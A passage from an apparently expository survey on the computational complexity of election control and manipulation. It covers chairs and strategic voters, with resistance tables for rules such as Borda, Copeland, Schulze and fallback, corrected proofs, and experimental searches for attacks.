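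Partition problems have no limit on the chair's actions that could be set to zero. The chair can keep all the voters together but does not have to, so a manipulation instance does not automatically become a partition instance with the same answer.

### Rules that reach the upper bounds

An upper bound might be higher than any rule requires. Fitzsimmons and colleagues show that most of these bounds are needed by constructing rules that reach them. Their example for constructive control by adding candidates in CF starts from a statement of the form "there is an x such that for all y, ψ is true", where x and y each consist of ℓ true-or-false values.

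At first, the election has one candidate, p, whose name encodes ψ, and one voter, who is a manipulator. For each xᵢ, the chair may add a candidate whose name ends in 1, for "true", or one whose name ends in 0, for "false". The manipulator then sets yᵢ to true by ranking the i-th added candidate above p, or to false by ranking it below p. The rule elects everyone if exactly ℓ candidates were added and these values make ψ true, and nobody otherwise.

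Suppose ψ is "x or y", where x and y are each a single true-or-false value. The chair adds the "true" candidate for x, and p wins however the manipulator votes. If ψ is "x and y are equal", the chair cannot succeed, because the manipulator sees the chair's choice and votes for the opposite value. In general, the chair succeeds exactly when the original statement is true. Deciding whether statements of this form are true is NP^NP-complete, so the control problem is too. The chair may add all 2ℓ available candidates, so the proof also covers the version with no limit on how many can be added.

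Fitzsimmons and colleagues prove matching lower bounds for all the adding and deleting problems in CF and MF, including coDP-completeness for deleting voters in CF. Among the partition problems, they prove matching bounds only for constructive partition of voters.

The third-level proof for TP was the hardest, because the manipulators' first votes no longer count in the final, yet the result still has to depend on them. In the construction, the first round promotes a different set of tied candidates for each first vote, so the list of finalists shows which vote was cast. This would not work under TE, where the final has at most two candidates.

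Fitzsimmons and colleagues call these constructions artificial. The rules read formulas from candidates' names and elect everyone or nobody depending on the solution, so they provide little evidence about how hard control is under rules that people use.

Manipulation can be complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy even without a chair, under a better-known rule called the Slater rule. This rule chooses a ranking of the candidates that contradicts as few head-to-head results as possible. *Kemeny Consensus Complexity* (2021) proves that manipulation under the Slater rule is NP^NP-complete when candidates can have weights, even with only one manipulator. But finding the winners under this rule is already hard, so part of that complexity comes from the rule and not from a contest between opponents.

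## Do manipulators make control harder under familiar voting rules?

Fitzsimmons and colleagues prove that under plurality, Condorcet and approval voting, every control problem in P stays in P when manipulators help the chair (M+), oppose the chair and vote second (CF), or oppose the chair and vote first (MF). The theorem covers every standard action, including partition of voters with manipulators who vote first. With weighted votes and three candidates, however, manipulators who help the chair make an easy problem NP-complete under veto, and those who oppose the chair put a Borda problem outside NP unless NP = coNP.

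### When the best vote is obvious

For many control types, the manipulators' best votes don't depend on what the chair does:

| Rule and action | To help p | To stop p |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality, adding or deleting voters | Vote for p | All vote for p's strongest rival |
| Condorcet, adding or deleting anyone | Rank p first | Rank p last |
| Approval, adding or deleting anyone | Approve only p | Approve everyone except p |

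An algorithm can fill in these votes and then solve an ordinary control problem, so it makes no difference who acts first.

The same reasoning applies to some of the hard problems. Constructive control by adding or deleting voters is NP-complete under Condorcet and approval voting. It stays NP-complete with hostile manipulators because we know in advance how they will vote. Under plurality, constructive control by adding or deleting candidates also stays NP-complete if the chair acts first, since the manipulators then back the strongest rival in the race. If the manipulators vote first, they have to rank the candidates without knowing who will run. The general results show only that this version is NP-hard and in coNP^NP.

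### Helpful manipulators and partition of voters

Partition of voters under plurality with ties-eliminate (TE) is less straightforward, because a manipulator can sometimes help p by voting for someone else. In an example from Fitzsimmons and colleagues, one voter ranks p > a > b, 100 rank a > b > p, 101 rank b > a > p, and one manipulator sides with the chair. The chair puts the voter who ranks p first alone in one group and everyone else in the other.

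If the manipulator votes for p, b wins the second group by 101 votes to 100 and beats p in the final by 201 to 2. If the manipulator votes for a instead, a and b tie, TE eliminates both, and p wins unopposed.

However, the chair can also make p win with the manipulator voting for p, by choosing a different partition:

| Manipulator's vote | First group | Second group | Who advances |
|---|---|---|---|
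| For a | p 1 | a 101, b 101 | p |
| For p | p 2, b 1 | a 100, b 100 | p |

The chair has moved the manipulator and one of b's supporters to p's group. This keeps the tie between a and b.

The same exchange works in general. Suppose that some partition and some manipulators' votes make p win. Candidate p must win one group alone, and any manipulators in that group can switch to p without changing this. As long as the other group contains a manipulator who votes for some candidate a other than p, the chair does the following:

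1. The manipulator switches to p and moves to p's group.
2. For every candidate except a, one supporter moves to p's group too, if the other group has one. If that supporter is a manipulator, they also switch to p.

In p's group, p gains at least one vote each time and no rival gains more than one, so p remains its only winner. In the other group, every candidate with any votes loses exactly one, so the same candidates stay in the lead unless the group becomes empty and everyone ties.

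If a rival c advances from that group at the end, c also advanced at the start and failed to beat p in the final. Every vote that changed now goes to p, so c still fails to beat p. If no rival advances, p wins unopposed.

So if the chair can succeed, the chair can succeed with every manipulator voting for p. The algorithm fills in those votes and runs the vote-counting test for ordinary control. In the example, b leads a by one vote. To pass the test, p must have more supporters than the size of that lead, or at least tie b head to head. The manipulator's vote raises p's supporters from one to two, so p passes a test it would otherwise fail.

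The exchange argument needed a repair of its own: Fitzsimmons and colleagues corrected a flaw in their 2013 version a year later.

A destructive chair can send any candidate to the final by putting one manipulator alone in a group. This is enough to stop p if some candidate can beat p head to head with the manipulators' support.

### Keeping hostile manipulators in p's group

When the manipulators oppose the chair, the chair has to put them where they can do no harm. Suppose that three voters rank p first, five rank a first and four rank b first, that the supporters of a and b all rank p last, and that there is one hostile manipulator. The chair can use this partition:

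| Group | Supporters of p | Supporters of a | Supporters of b | Manipulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The manipulator can raise candidate a to at most two votes, so p wins the first group. In the second group, a and b tie, and there is no manipulator to break it. Candidate p therefore wins however the manipulator votes.

With two manipulators the chair fails, because both can vote for a and bring its total to seven votes. At most two of those votes can be in the group that p wins, so a has at least five in the other group. It beats b there and then beats p.

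Fitzsimmons and colleagues prove that this test is enough in general. A candidate is a threat if they could beat p head to head with all the manipulators' support, and r is the threat with the most first-place votes. If some partition makes p win when every manipulator votes for r, then some partition makes p win however they vote.

To find it, the chair swaps manipulators in the second group for ordinary supporters of r in p's group. This changes nothing as long as the manipulators vote for r. It stops in one of two situations:

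- **The second group has no manipulators left.** The chair then rearranges the ordinary voters so that no other threat has more supporters than r in either group. Since p could win the first group with every manipulator there voting for r, p can also win it if they vote for someone else.
- **All of r's ordinary supporters are in the second group, with some manipulators.** Even with all those votes, r did not win the group alone, so p or some harmless candidate must have had at least as many. The chair leaves that candidate's votes there, and no other threat can win the group alone either.

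The chair therefore gains nothing by waiting to see the manipulators' votes, so CF and MF collapse for this problem.

The theorem does not cover revoting, but revoting would not help the manipulators here. If p reaches the final and loses to c, the manipulators could have ranked c first and p last from the start. Candidate c would still have won the second group, and p would have either been eliminated in the first round or lost to c in the final.

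The destructive versions also collapse. In the example with 100 and 101 votes, suppose the manipulator wants p to win and the chair wants to stop p. If the manipulator is in the second group, they can vote for a to create the tie that saves p. The chair can prevent this by moving the manipulator to p's group, so that b wins the second group and then the final. In general, the algorithm only has to check whether some partition stops p when every manipulator votes for p.

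For approval voting, Fitzsimmons and colleagues use the same idea for both tie rules. Their proof for ties-promote relies on the algorithm that Hemaspaandra and colleagues corrected in March 2026, but the theorem still holds.

### Partition of candidates

For constructive partition of candidates under Condorcet and approval voting with TE, the chair still needs to test only the split between p and everyone else. Helpful manipulators may have to both support p and stop a strong rival from advancing from the other group.

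Suppose that c has ten approvals, d has eight and p has three, and that two manipulators support the chair, who puts c and d in one group and p in the other. If the manipulators approve only p, c wins its group and then beats p by ten approvals to five. If they approve both p and d, c and d tie at ten approvals each and are both eliminated, so p wins unopposed. The manipulators can force such a tie whenever c's lead over the next candidate is no larger than the number of manipulators.

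The effect can be extreme under Condorcet voting. Suppose two voters rank c > d > p, one ranks d > c > p, and a single manipulator votes p > d > c. Candidates c and d tie at two votes each, so their group has no Condorcet winner and p wins, although every ordinary voter ranks p last. If the manipulator had voted p > c > d, c would have won the group and the final.

Hostile manipulators have a simpler task. They need one candidate who, with all their support, would win the other group and stop p from winning the final. An algorithm can check each candidate in turn.

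### Weighted veto: help is harder to use than opposition

Shareholder votes are weighted, and in 1866 Sweden began weighting votes by wealth, counting some voters up to 5,000 times. In such elections, the chair can still add or delete at most k voters, whatever their total weight.

Fitzsimmons and colleagues compare veto and Borda with three candidates. The table gives their results for constructive control, along with the earlier results they build on:

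| Problem | Veto | Borda |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation alone | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Adding or deleting voters alone | In P | NP-complete |
| Adding or deleting voters, M+ | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Adding or deleting voters, CF | In P | NP-complete |
| Adding voters, MF | In P | NP-hard and coNP-hard |
| Deleting voters, MF | In P | NP-hard |

Under veto, helpful manipulators have to divide their vetoes between p's two rivals, a and b. This can be as hard as the NP-complete Partition problem, which is unrelated to control by partition. The Partition problem is to decide whether some of a given set of positive whole numbers, which add up to 2K, add up to exactly K.

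Let the numbers be the manipulators' weights, and let one ordinary voter of weight K rank p last. The chair may not add or delete anyone. Candidate p wins or ties only if a and b each receive vetoes with a total weight of at least K, so the manipulators must split into two groups of equal weight.

Hostile manipulators target only p, so they all rank p last whether they or the chair act first. The chair then faces an ordinary control problem. To delete voters, the chair removes the heaviest ones who rank p last. To add voters, the chair tries every way of dividing the k additions between voters who rank a last and voters who rank b last, and adds the heaviest voters from each group.

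### Weighted Borda: a problem outside NP and coNP

Under Borda, it matters whether the chair or the manipulators act first. If the chair acts first, the manipulators can see which rival is easier to push past p. A computer can check a proposed plan by testing two cases, one where all the manipulators vote a > b > p and one where all vote b > a > p, so the problem stays in NP.

If the manipulators vote first, the chair can respond by helping the weaker rival. Fitzsimmons and colleagues use this in a reduction from Partition. The Borda election in the previous section was a small instance of that reduction. The registered voters are manipulators whose weights are the numbers to be partitioned, with total 2K. Two unregistered voters have weight 3K − 1 each. One ranks p > a > b, the other ranks p > b > a, and the chair may add at most one of them.

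If the weights can be split equally, half the weight votes a > b > p and the other half votes b > a > p. The chair then falls one point short:

| Chair's action | Points for p | Points for a | Points for b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nobody | 0 | 3K | 3K |
| Add p > a > b | 6K − 2 | 6K − 1 | 3K |
| Add p > b > a | 6K − 2 | 3K | 6K − 1 |

If no equal split exists, a and b cannot both reach 3K points. Suppose a is the weaker, with at most 3K − 1 points. Candidate b has at most 4K, even if every manipulator ranks b first. The chair adds the voter who ranks p > a > b. Candidate p then has at least 6K − 2 points, a has at most 6K − 2 and b has at most 4K, so p wins or ties.

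The manipulators can therefore stop the chair exactly when the answer to the Partition problem is yes. The control problem is coNP-hard because yes-instances of Partition, which is NP-complete, become no-instances of control. It is also NP-hard, because control by adding voters is already NP-complete without manipulators.

So unless NP = coNP, this problem is in neither class, even though control alone and manipulation alone are both in NP.

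The manipulators can easily stop p when there is no chair. The problem becomes coNP-hard when a chair responds to their votes, because they must then keep both rivals equally strong.

The hardness also depends on the weights. Three candidates allow only six rankings, so if every voter has weight 1, a polynomial-time algorithm can try every combination of how many manipulators cast each ranking and how many voters with each ranking the chair chooses.

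### Later work and open questions

The 2014, 2017 and 2020 versions of the paper all end with the same open questions. The first is exactly how hard the Borda problem is. It is in coNP^NP, but nobody had shown whether it is among the hardest problems in that class. The others are whether any rule that is already hard to control or manipulate, such as Llull, Copeland, fallback or Schulze, reaches the higher levels of the polynomial hierarchy when manipulators oppose the chair.

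In the 2020 version of their paper, Fitzsimmons and colleagues discuss models from other research in which a defender tries to preserve the original election result against an attacker who uses control or bribery. Neither side in those models consists of strategic voters.

*Complexity of Conformant Election Manipulation* (2023) studies manipulators who may cast only votes that someone else in the election has already cast. It reduces this problem to a version of control in which the chair must add an exact number of voters. The available voters have copies of the existing ballots, and the chair adds one voter for each manipulator. There is no reduction in the other direction unless P = NP. Because the chair makes the manipulators' choices in this reduction, the result does not settle what happens when a chair and manipulators act against each other.

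## How do other voting rules fare against the same control types?

Fallback voting and normalized range voting have the most proven resistances of any natural rule whose winners are easy to compute. Each resists 20 of the 22 standard control types, all except destructive control by adding voters and by deleting voters. Borda, Copeland and Schulze voting resist every constructive type, but destructive control that acts on the candidates is often easy under these rules.

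### How resistance became a score

The 22 control types combine each of the 11 standard actions with either a constructive or a destructive goal, in a single-winner model. According to *Control Complexity in Bucklin and Fallback Voting*, a central quest of the field is to find a natural voting rule that resists as many of these types as possible. The artificial combinations of rules in *Hybrid Elections Broaden Complexity-Theoretic Resistance to Control* can resist every type, but they don't count as natural because they were built for that purpose.

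Copeland voting was the first natural rule proven to resist every constructive control type, 15 years after the first paper on control. SP-AV, a variant of approval voting, was then shown to resist 19 types, constructive and destructive combined. When the set of candidates changes, SP-AV changes voters' approvals so that every ballot still approves of someone and disapproves of someone. In March 2011, fallback voting was shown to resist 20 types without altering ballots in this way. A month later, a revised version of Menton's *Normalized Range Voting Broadly Resists Control* (2010) showed the same number for normalized range voting. The researchers who studied fallback voting considered the original project "essentially completed", partly because they thought the two remaining types, both destructive, mattered less.

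The score counts some problems twice. Hemaspaandra and colleagues found that some control types collapse into the same problem, so the 22 types are at most 21 different problems in the unique-winner model (UW) and at most 20 in the nonunique-winner model (NUW).

Removing duplicate control types can change how voting rules rank. Plurality resists 16 types and Copeland 15, but in UW one of plurality's 16 is a duplicate, which leaves 15 hard problems out of 21 distinct ones. Copeland has 15 hard problems out of 19, because its only duplicates are among the four destructive types that partition candidates, which are all easy and coincide in UW.

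Counting resistances also leaves out immunity, which is better protection than resistance. Approval voting resists only four of the 22 control types but is immune to nine others.

Published totals may not be comparable. *Control Complexity in Bucklin and Fallback Voting* counts seven vulnerabilities for Condorcet voting and nine for approval voting. The approval count uses the list of 22 control types, but the Condorcet count matches a shorter list that has only one version of adding candidates and does not separate TE from TP. On the list of 22, Condorcet voting has 11 vulnerabilities.

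### The rules and their results

Maximin and Schulze both rely on head-to-head results:

- **Maximin** scores each candidate by their worst head-to-head result: the smallest number of voters who prefer them to any one opponent.
- **Schulze** looks at chains of head-to-head victories, and a chain is as strong as its narrowest margin. A candidate wins if no rival has a stronger chain to them than they have to that rival.

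Copeland gives each candidate half a point for a tied head-to-head contest, while Llull gives each a full point. Ranked pairs breaks ties in a fixed order. Under Bucklin and fallback, if several candidates first reach a majority at the same level, the one with the most votes at that level wins.

Each cell of the table gives the constructive result first and the destructive result second. R means resistant and V means vulnerable. A question mark means the latest study used for the entry did not settle the case, and a dash means only that the table gives no classification.

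| Rule and winner model | AC | UAC | DC | PC and RPC, TE | PC and RPC, TP | AV | DV | PV, TE | PV, TP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda (NUW) | R / V | R / V | R / V | R / V | R / V | R / V | R / V | R / – | R / R |
| Veto (both) | R / R | R / R | R / R | R / R | R / R | V / V | V / V | V / V | R / R |
| Maximin (UW) | R / V | V / V | V / V | – / V | – / V | R / R | R / R | – / – | – / – |
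| Copeland (both) | R / V | R / V | R / V | R / V | R / V | R / R | R / R | R / R | R / R |
| Llull (both) | R / V | V / V | R / V | R / V | R / V | R / R | R / R | R / R | R / R |
| Schulze (NUW) | R / ? | R / ? | R / V | R / V | R / V | R / R | R / R | R / R | R / R |
| Ranked pairs (both) | R / R | – / – | R / R | ? / V | ? / V | R / R | R / R | ? / ? | ? / ? |
| Bucklin (UW) | R / R | R / R | R / R | R / R | R / R | R / V | R / V | R / R | R / ? |
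| Fallback (UW) | R / R | R / R | R / R | R / R | R / R | R / V | R / V | R / R | R / R |
| Normalized range (UW) | R / R | R / R | R / R | R / R | R / R | R / V | R / V | R / R | R / R |

No rule in the table is immune to any of the classified control types. Under all of them, the winner can change when a losing candidate leaves the race.

### Veto behaves like plurality

Veto has the same classification as plurality for all 22 types. Control by adding or deleting voters is easy because each ballot counts against only one candidate, so the chair can count last places just as first places are counted under plurality.

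Candidate control is hard because the Hitting Set election for plurality has a mirror image. Suppose again that there are q elements and some sets of elements, and that we want at most k elements that hit every set, where k is smaller than q. The candidates are c, w and the elements:

| Ballot | Number of voters | With sets {1, 2} and {2, 3}, and k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| For each set: c > other elements > w > its elements | 2(k + 1) | 4 for each set |
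| For each element b: w > other elements > c > b | 2 | 2 for each element |
| c > elements > w | 2(q − k) − 1 | 3 |
| For each element b: c > w > other elements > b | Enough to stop b from winning | 20 for each element |

Candidate w comes last on a set's ballots if none of its elements is running. Candidate c comes last on two ballots for every element that is missing. The chair therefore wants to have few elements in the race, but enough to hit every set:

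| Elements running | Last places for c | Last places for w | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 7 | c |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | w |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 3 | c |

If t ≥ 1 elements are running and ℓ sets contain none of them, c has 1 + 2(k − t) − 2(k + 1)ℓ more last places than w, the same formula as for plurality. So c fails to be the unique winner only when the candidates include w and a hitting set of size at most k.

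This proves hardness for both goals when the chair adds candidates, with or without a limit, and for destructive control by deleting candidates. It also proves hardness for every type of control by partitioning candidates. There, the chair puts c, w and the hitting set in a first-round group, where w eliminates c, and w then beats any elements in the final. For constructive control by deleting candidates, the election needs several copies of c so that the chair cannot delete them all.

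### Copeland: hard to win, often easy to block

*Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* proves that Copeland voting resists all 11 constructive control types. A short reduction from Vertex Cover shows resistance to adding a limited number of candidates. Vertex Cover is the NP-complete problem of deciding whether we can choose at most k people in a network so that every friendship includes at least one of them.

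The original candidates include p and one candidate for each friendship. Each person is a possible spoiler. The head-to-head results are as follows:

- Candidate p beats every spoiler.
- A friendship candidate loses to the two people in that friendship and beats every other spoiler.

A few extra candidates adjust the starting scores so that every friendship candidate is one point ahead of p and everyone else is far behind. Ballots with these results always exist because we can make x beat y without affecting any other pair by adding two voters. One ranks x > y > everyone else, and the other ranks everyone else in the opposite order and then x > y.

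When the chair adds t people, p gains t points. Each friendship candidate also gains t points, minus one for each of its two members who is among the people added. So p catches up with all the friendship candidates exactly when every friendship includes an added person.

Suppose that Ann and Ben are friends, Ben and Cat are friends, and the chair may add one person:

| Person added | Points for p | Points for Ann–Ben | Points for Ben–Cat | Does p win or tie? |
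|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 11 | 11 | No |
| Ann | 11 | 11 | 12 | No |
| Ben | 11 | 11 | 11 | Yes |
| Cat | 11 | 12 | 11 | No |

For UW, the friendship candidates start level with p instead of one point ahead. The relevant contests have no ties, so the proof works whatever a tie is worth, including for Llull. The proof does not cover unlimited adding, because the chair could then always succeed by adding everyone.

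As under Borda, destructive candidate control is easy under Copeland because each candidate changes p's lead over a given rival by a fixed amount. *Candidate nomination for Condorcet-consistent voting rules* (2025) reports that Copeland is vulnerable to destructive control by adding, deleting or partitioning candidates, however many points a tied head-to-head contest is worth.

A single voter can affect many head-to-head results at once, and Copeland resists all voter control for both goals.

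### Maximin and the number of spoilers

Under maximin, adding a candidate can lower the scores of those already running but never raise them. In constructive control, a chair with no limit on additions can therefore add many candidates and leave out those who block p. With a limit, the chair must find a small combination that lowers the scores of all p's strong rivals. Faliszewski and colleagues prove that adding a limited number of candidates is NP-hard, while adding an unlimited number and deleting a limited number are both in P.

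A chair who wants to stop p from winning needs to add at most two spoilers. One is a rival who can match or overtake p, and the other is an opponent against whom p does badly. Either may already be in the race. Any further spoiler could only lower the rival's score, so the chair can test every pair.

Destructive partition of candidates is even simpler. As under Copeland and Schulze, the chair can keep p from winning in the UW model exactly when p is not the Condorcet winner, and the same partitions work.

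### Borda: the last cases took until 2021

Borda is resistant to every standard type of constructive control. The survey by Chen and colleagues dates the proof for adding voters to 2007, adding a limited number of candidates to 2011, deleting voters to 2016 and deleting candidates to 2017. Neveling and Rothe (2021) settled the remaining cases, including adding an unlimited number of candidates, in *Control complexity in Borda elections*.

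In Borda elections, the winner model makes little difference to control by adding or deleting votes or candidates. *Controlling Borda Elections by Adding or Deleting either Votes or Candidates* (2024) presents its results in the unique-winner model (UW) and notes that similar algorithms and reductions give the corresponding results when joint winners are allowed.

Destructive partition of candidates is in P in the NUW model, like destructive adding and deleting. By the conditions behind the universal collapses, the chair only has to find a set of candidates that includes p and in which some rival at least ties with p (under TE) or finishes ahead of p (under TP). For each rival d, the chair keeps only p, d and every candidate whose presence reduces p's lead over d. If d does not meet the condition in that set, d cannot meet it in any set.

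The only hardness result for destructive control in Borda's row is for partition of voters with TP, the tie rule that also makes this problem hard under plurality.

### Why Bucklin, fallback and normalized range voting resist so much

Bucklin is the special case of fallback voting in which every voter approves every candidate. *Bucklin Voting is Broadly Resistant to Control* (2010) uses this to transfer results between the two rules. Because every Bucklin election is a fallback election, a control problem that is hard under Bucklin is also hard under fallback, and a fast algorithm for a control problem under fallback also works under Bucklin.

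Hardness under fallback does not imply hardness under Bucklin, because a proof for fallback may depend on voters who disapprove of some candidates. This is why Bucklin's row has a question mark. *Control Complexity in Bucklin and Fallback Voting* proves that destructive partition of voters with TP is hard under fallback but leaves the question open for Bucklin. Bucklin is therefore proven resistant to 19 control types and may be resistant to one more.

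Normalized range voting gets its resistance to candidate control from the stretching of ballots. Menton gives an example with scores from 0 to 2:

| Number of voters | Score for a | Score for b | Score for c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Candidate a wins with 14 points to 12 for b and 8 for c. If c leaves, the last four voters' remaining scores of 0 for a and 1 for b are rescaled to 0 and 2, and b wins with 16 points.

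Without normalization, candidate a would still win by 14 to 12. Ordinary range voting has the same classification as approval voting, including its immunities, because removing a candidate does not affect anyone else's total. Normalization turns those immunities, along with several vulnerabilities, into resistance. A rule can therefore get a high resistance score by being more sensitive to who is running. That sensitivity may be a disadvantage for an organisation that worries about candidates dropping out for innocent reasons.

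### Schulze voting and a flawed proof

Organisations such as the Wikimedia Foundation and several Pirate Parties have used Schulze voting. *Manipulation and Control Complexity of Schulze Voting* illustrates the rule with eight voters: three rank a > b > c, three rank b > c > a, and two rank c > a > b. Candidate a beats b by two votes, b beats c by four, and c beats a by two. The chain of victories from b through c to a has strength two, the same as a's victory over b, so neither has the stronger chain. Candidates a and b both win. Candidate c loses because b's chain to c has strength four, while c's chain to b has strength two.

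The same paper gives a reduction from 3SAT for constructive control by deleting candidates. In *Toward Completing the Picture of Control in Schulze and Ranked Pairs Elections*, Maushagen, Niclaus and colleagues (2024) found an error in that reduction.

For each clause, the election has several clause candidates and three literal candidates, one for each literal. A chain runs from the clause candidates through the three literal candidates to p. The chair may delete one candidate per clause and has to break every chain. The chair is meant to delete a literal candidate whose literal is true in a satisfying assignment.

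The election also has "negation" candidates for each pair of contradictory literals, to prevent the chair from treating a variable as both true and false. Both literals beat these candidates, who beat p. Candidate p needs a chain back to the negation candidates through one of the two literals, so p loses if the chair deletes both literals.

The negation candidates also create an unintended route to p. Maushagen and colleagues use a formula with two clauses:

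(x₁ or x₂ or not x₃) and (not x₁ or x₂ or x₃).

Setting x₁ and x₂ to true satisfies the formula, so the chair deletes x₁ from the first clause and x₂ from the second. But the second clause's candidates still beat "not x₁", who beats a negation candidate, who beats p. Every victory in the original election has a margin of two, so this chain is as strong as the one the chair broke. Since p has no chain back to the clause candidates, p still loses. No other two deletions work either, so the reduction maps a yes-instance of 3SAT to a no-instance of control.

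The repair changes the margins:

| Chain | Strength in the original election | Strength in the corrected election |
|---|---|---|
| Clause candidates to p through the three literals | 2 | 4 |
| Clause candidates to p through a negation candidate | 2 | 2 |
| p to the clause candidates | None | 2 |

The detour is now only as strong as p's chain back, which is enough for p to win jointly. The chair still has to break the main chain for every clause and still cannot delete two contradictory literals. Curtis Menton, who co-wrote the original proof, agreed that this fixes it. Maushagen and colleagues also adjusted the margins to prove the result in UW, a case earlier work had not covered.

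Schulze was therefore correctly classified as resistant, although the proof was wrong. Maushagen and colleagues rely on this classification to show that Schulze also resists constructive control by replacing candidates, which is not one of the standard 44 types. Their proof starts from the deletion problem and adds candidates whom every voter ranks last. These candidates never affect the winners under Schulze, so the chair can use them as replacements.

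*Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* had made a similar repair earlier. It found that the 1992 proof for constructive control by deleting voters under Condorcet voting used ballots with ties, which the 1992 paper's model did not allow, and it supplied a valid proof.

### What remains open for Schulze and ranked pairs

To stop p from winning under Schulze by deleting candidates, the chair needs a rival c whose chain to p is stronger than any chain from p to c. Deletions cannot strengthen a chain, so the chair has to break p's strong chains to c without breaking c's best chain to p.

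An early version of *Manipulation and Control Complexity of Schulze Voting* claimed polynomial-time algorithms for destructive control by deleting candidates and by adding candidates. Both claims were later withdrawn and the problems listed as open. Maushagen and colleagues re-established the result for deletion in the NUW model. They prove that if the chair can succeed, the chair can do so by deleting only candidates who directly beat a particular rival c. This narrows the search enough for a polynomial-time algorithm.

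Their algorithm does not work in the unique-winner (UW) model, and they leave that case open. The table by Chen and colleagues lists Schulze as vulnerable to this control type without distinguishing between winner models.

Ranked pairs resists both constructive and destructive control by adding or deleting a limited number of candidates or voters. Maushagen and colleagues note that most partition cases were still unsolved in 2024. However, the destructive types that partition candidates are easy if ties are broken by a fixed order. The chair can stop p exactly when some rival would beat p in a two-candidate election. If such a rival exists, the chair makes those two a first-round group. Otherwise, the procedure never accepts a result against p, so p wins whichever other candidates run.

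For Schulze, destructive control by adding candidates has not been classified, either with or without a limit on how many can be added. Chen and colleagues listed both cases as an open challenge in 2025. Cechlárová, Rothe and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Complexity Landscape of Nominee Selection in Schulze Voting*, cite the 2024 study as the recent work on controlling Schulze elections and mention no solution. The reduction for constructive adding does not settle the destructive cases, because there the chair needs only one rival with a stronger chain to p. An algorithm for deletion does not settle them either, because added candidates can create new chains in both directions.

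## How much does NP-hardness protect a real election?

NP-hardness is weak protection for a real election. It means that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm gives the right answer for every election. A chair has to solve only one election, which may be small, have few candidates, or have voters who all judge the candidates on the same left-right scale. Any of these can make an attack easy to find, even under a rule classified as resistant. Some hardness results, however, still hold for a chair who would accept a larger attack than necessary.

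### Searching for attacks by computer

In *Control Complexity in Bucklin, Fallback, and Plurality Voting*, Jörg Rothe and Lena Schend ran search programs on 1.8 million randomly generated elections. They tested 18 control types under Bucklin and fallback voting and 14 under plurality, leaving out those with known fast algorithms. The number of candidates was 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128, and so was the number of voters. For each of the 36 combinations, they generated 500 elections per problem in each of two models:

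- **Impartial culture:** every possible ballot is equally likely, and voters choose independently.
- **Two mainstreams:** two random ballots represent the main currents of opinion. Each voter casts the first with probability 1/3, the second with probability 1/3, and some other ballot otherwise.

When the chair could add or delete candidates or voters, the number added or deleted was limited to a third of the number of voters. The programs first checked for simple reasons why control was impossible. They then tried sets of candidates or voters, starting with the most promising, and stopped if they had found no answer after ten minutes.

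Each search therefore found an attack, ruled one out or left the question undecided. The counts for adding candidates under fallback voting give these totals, out of 18,000 elections per row:

| Goal and model | Attack found | Attack ruled out | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive, impartial culture | 660 (4%) | 8,109 (45%) | 9,231 (51%) |
| Constructive, two mainstreams | 379 (2%) | 8,578 (48%) | 9,043 (50%) |
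| Destructive, impartial culture | 13,623 (76%) | 2,370 (13%) | 2,007 (11%) |

Almost all the undecided elections are large. In the first row, the program settled every election with up to 16 candidates, except most of those with 16 candidates and 128 voters. With 32 or more candidates, it left 97% undecided. Rothe and Schend suspect that most of these elections have no successful attack, because the program usually found attacks quickly when they existed. If so, these elections are safe because no attack exists, and the difficulty of searching for one gives them no extra protection.

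Other problems were much easier to solve. For Bucklin voting under impartial culture, the next table gives the lowest and highest shares of elections with a known attack across the election sizes tested. These figures are lower bounds, since some undecided elections may also have attacks.

| Control type | Attack found | Undecided overall |
|---|---|---|
| Constructive, adding candidates | 0–23% | 50% |
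| Constructive, deleting candidates | 13–58% | 34% |
| Constructive, partition of voters, TE | 2–98% | 8% |
| Constructive, partition of voters, TP | 1–72% | 31% |
| Destructive, partition of voters, TE | 64–100% | 4% |
| Destructive, partition of voters, TP | 60–100% | 3% |

For constructive partition of voters, the program found clearly more attacks under ties-eliminate (TE) than under ties-promote (TP). The tie rule made little difference to the destructive version.

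The hardness proofs for partition of voters under Bucklin and fallback are among the most complicated in the field. Rothe and Schend think this helps explain why the problems were so easy in practice. The proofs rely on elaborately structured elections, which a random generator is unlikely to produce.

Random elections are also unlike real ones. Under impartial culture, the candidates tend to be about equally popular, so small changes can decide the result. With one exception, the programs found fewer attacks in the two-mainstreams model. For constructive partition of voters under plurality with TP, they found attacks in at most 13% of two-mainstreams elections at any size. They determined whether an attack existed in every case with up to 32 candidates, so at least 87% of those elections had none. The limits were also high, since few organisers could remove a third of the electorate.

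### When there are few candidates

Many real elections have thousands of voters but only a handful of candidates. Hemaspaandra, Lavaee and Menton (2012), in *Schulze and Ranked-Pairs Voting Are Fixed-Parameter Tractable to Bribe, Manipulate, and Control*, prove that this makes control much easier under both rules. Their algorithms run in time

f(j) · I^c,

where j is the number of candidates, I is the length of the input and c is a constant. The function f may grow very fast, but the power c is the same for every j. A problem with such an algorithm is *fixed-parameter tractable*, here with the number of candidates as the parameter.

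When the number of candidates j is fixed, candidate control is easy because the chair can try all 2^j subsets of candidates. For voter control, the chair can treat voters with the same ranking as interchangeable and decide only how many with each ranking to add or delete, which means choosing at most j! whole numbers. If linear inequalities can express the conditions for p to win, the problem becomes an integer program. Lenstra proved that integer programs with a fixed number of variables can be solved in polynomial time.

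This method does not apply directly to Schulze voting, because the winner depends on the strongest chains of victories, and the chair's action can change which chains are strongest. Hemaspaandra and colleagues therefore list every possible pattern of proof that a candidate wins. Each pattern specifies a strong chain from the winner to each rival and a weak link in every chain back. The number of patterns depends only on the number of candidates. For each pattern, an integer program tests whether the chair can make the pattern hold.

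The earlier Schulze election with eight voters shows how this works. Three voters rank a > b > c, three rank b > c > a, and two rank c > a > b, so a and b win jointly. Suppose the chair wants c to be a joint winner and deletes x, y and z voters from the three groups. The margins become:

- b over c: 4 − x − y + z
- c over a: 2 + x − y − z
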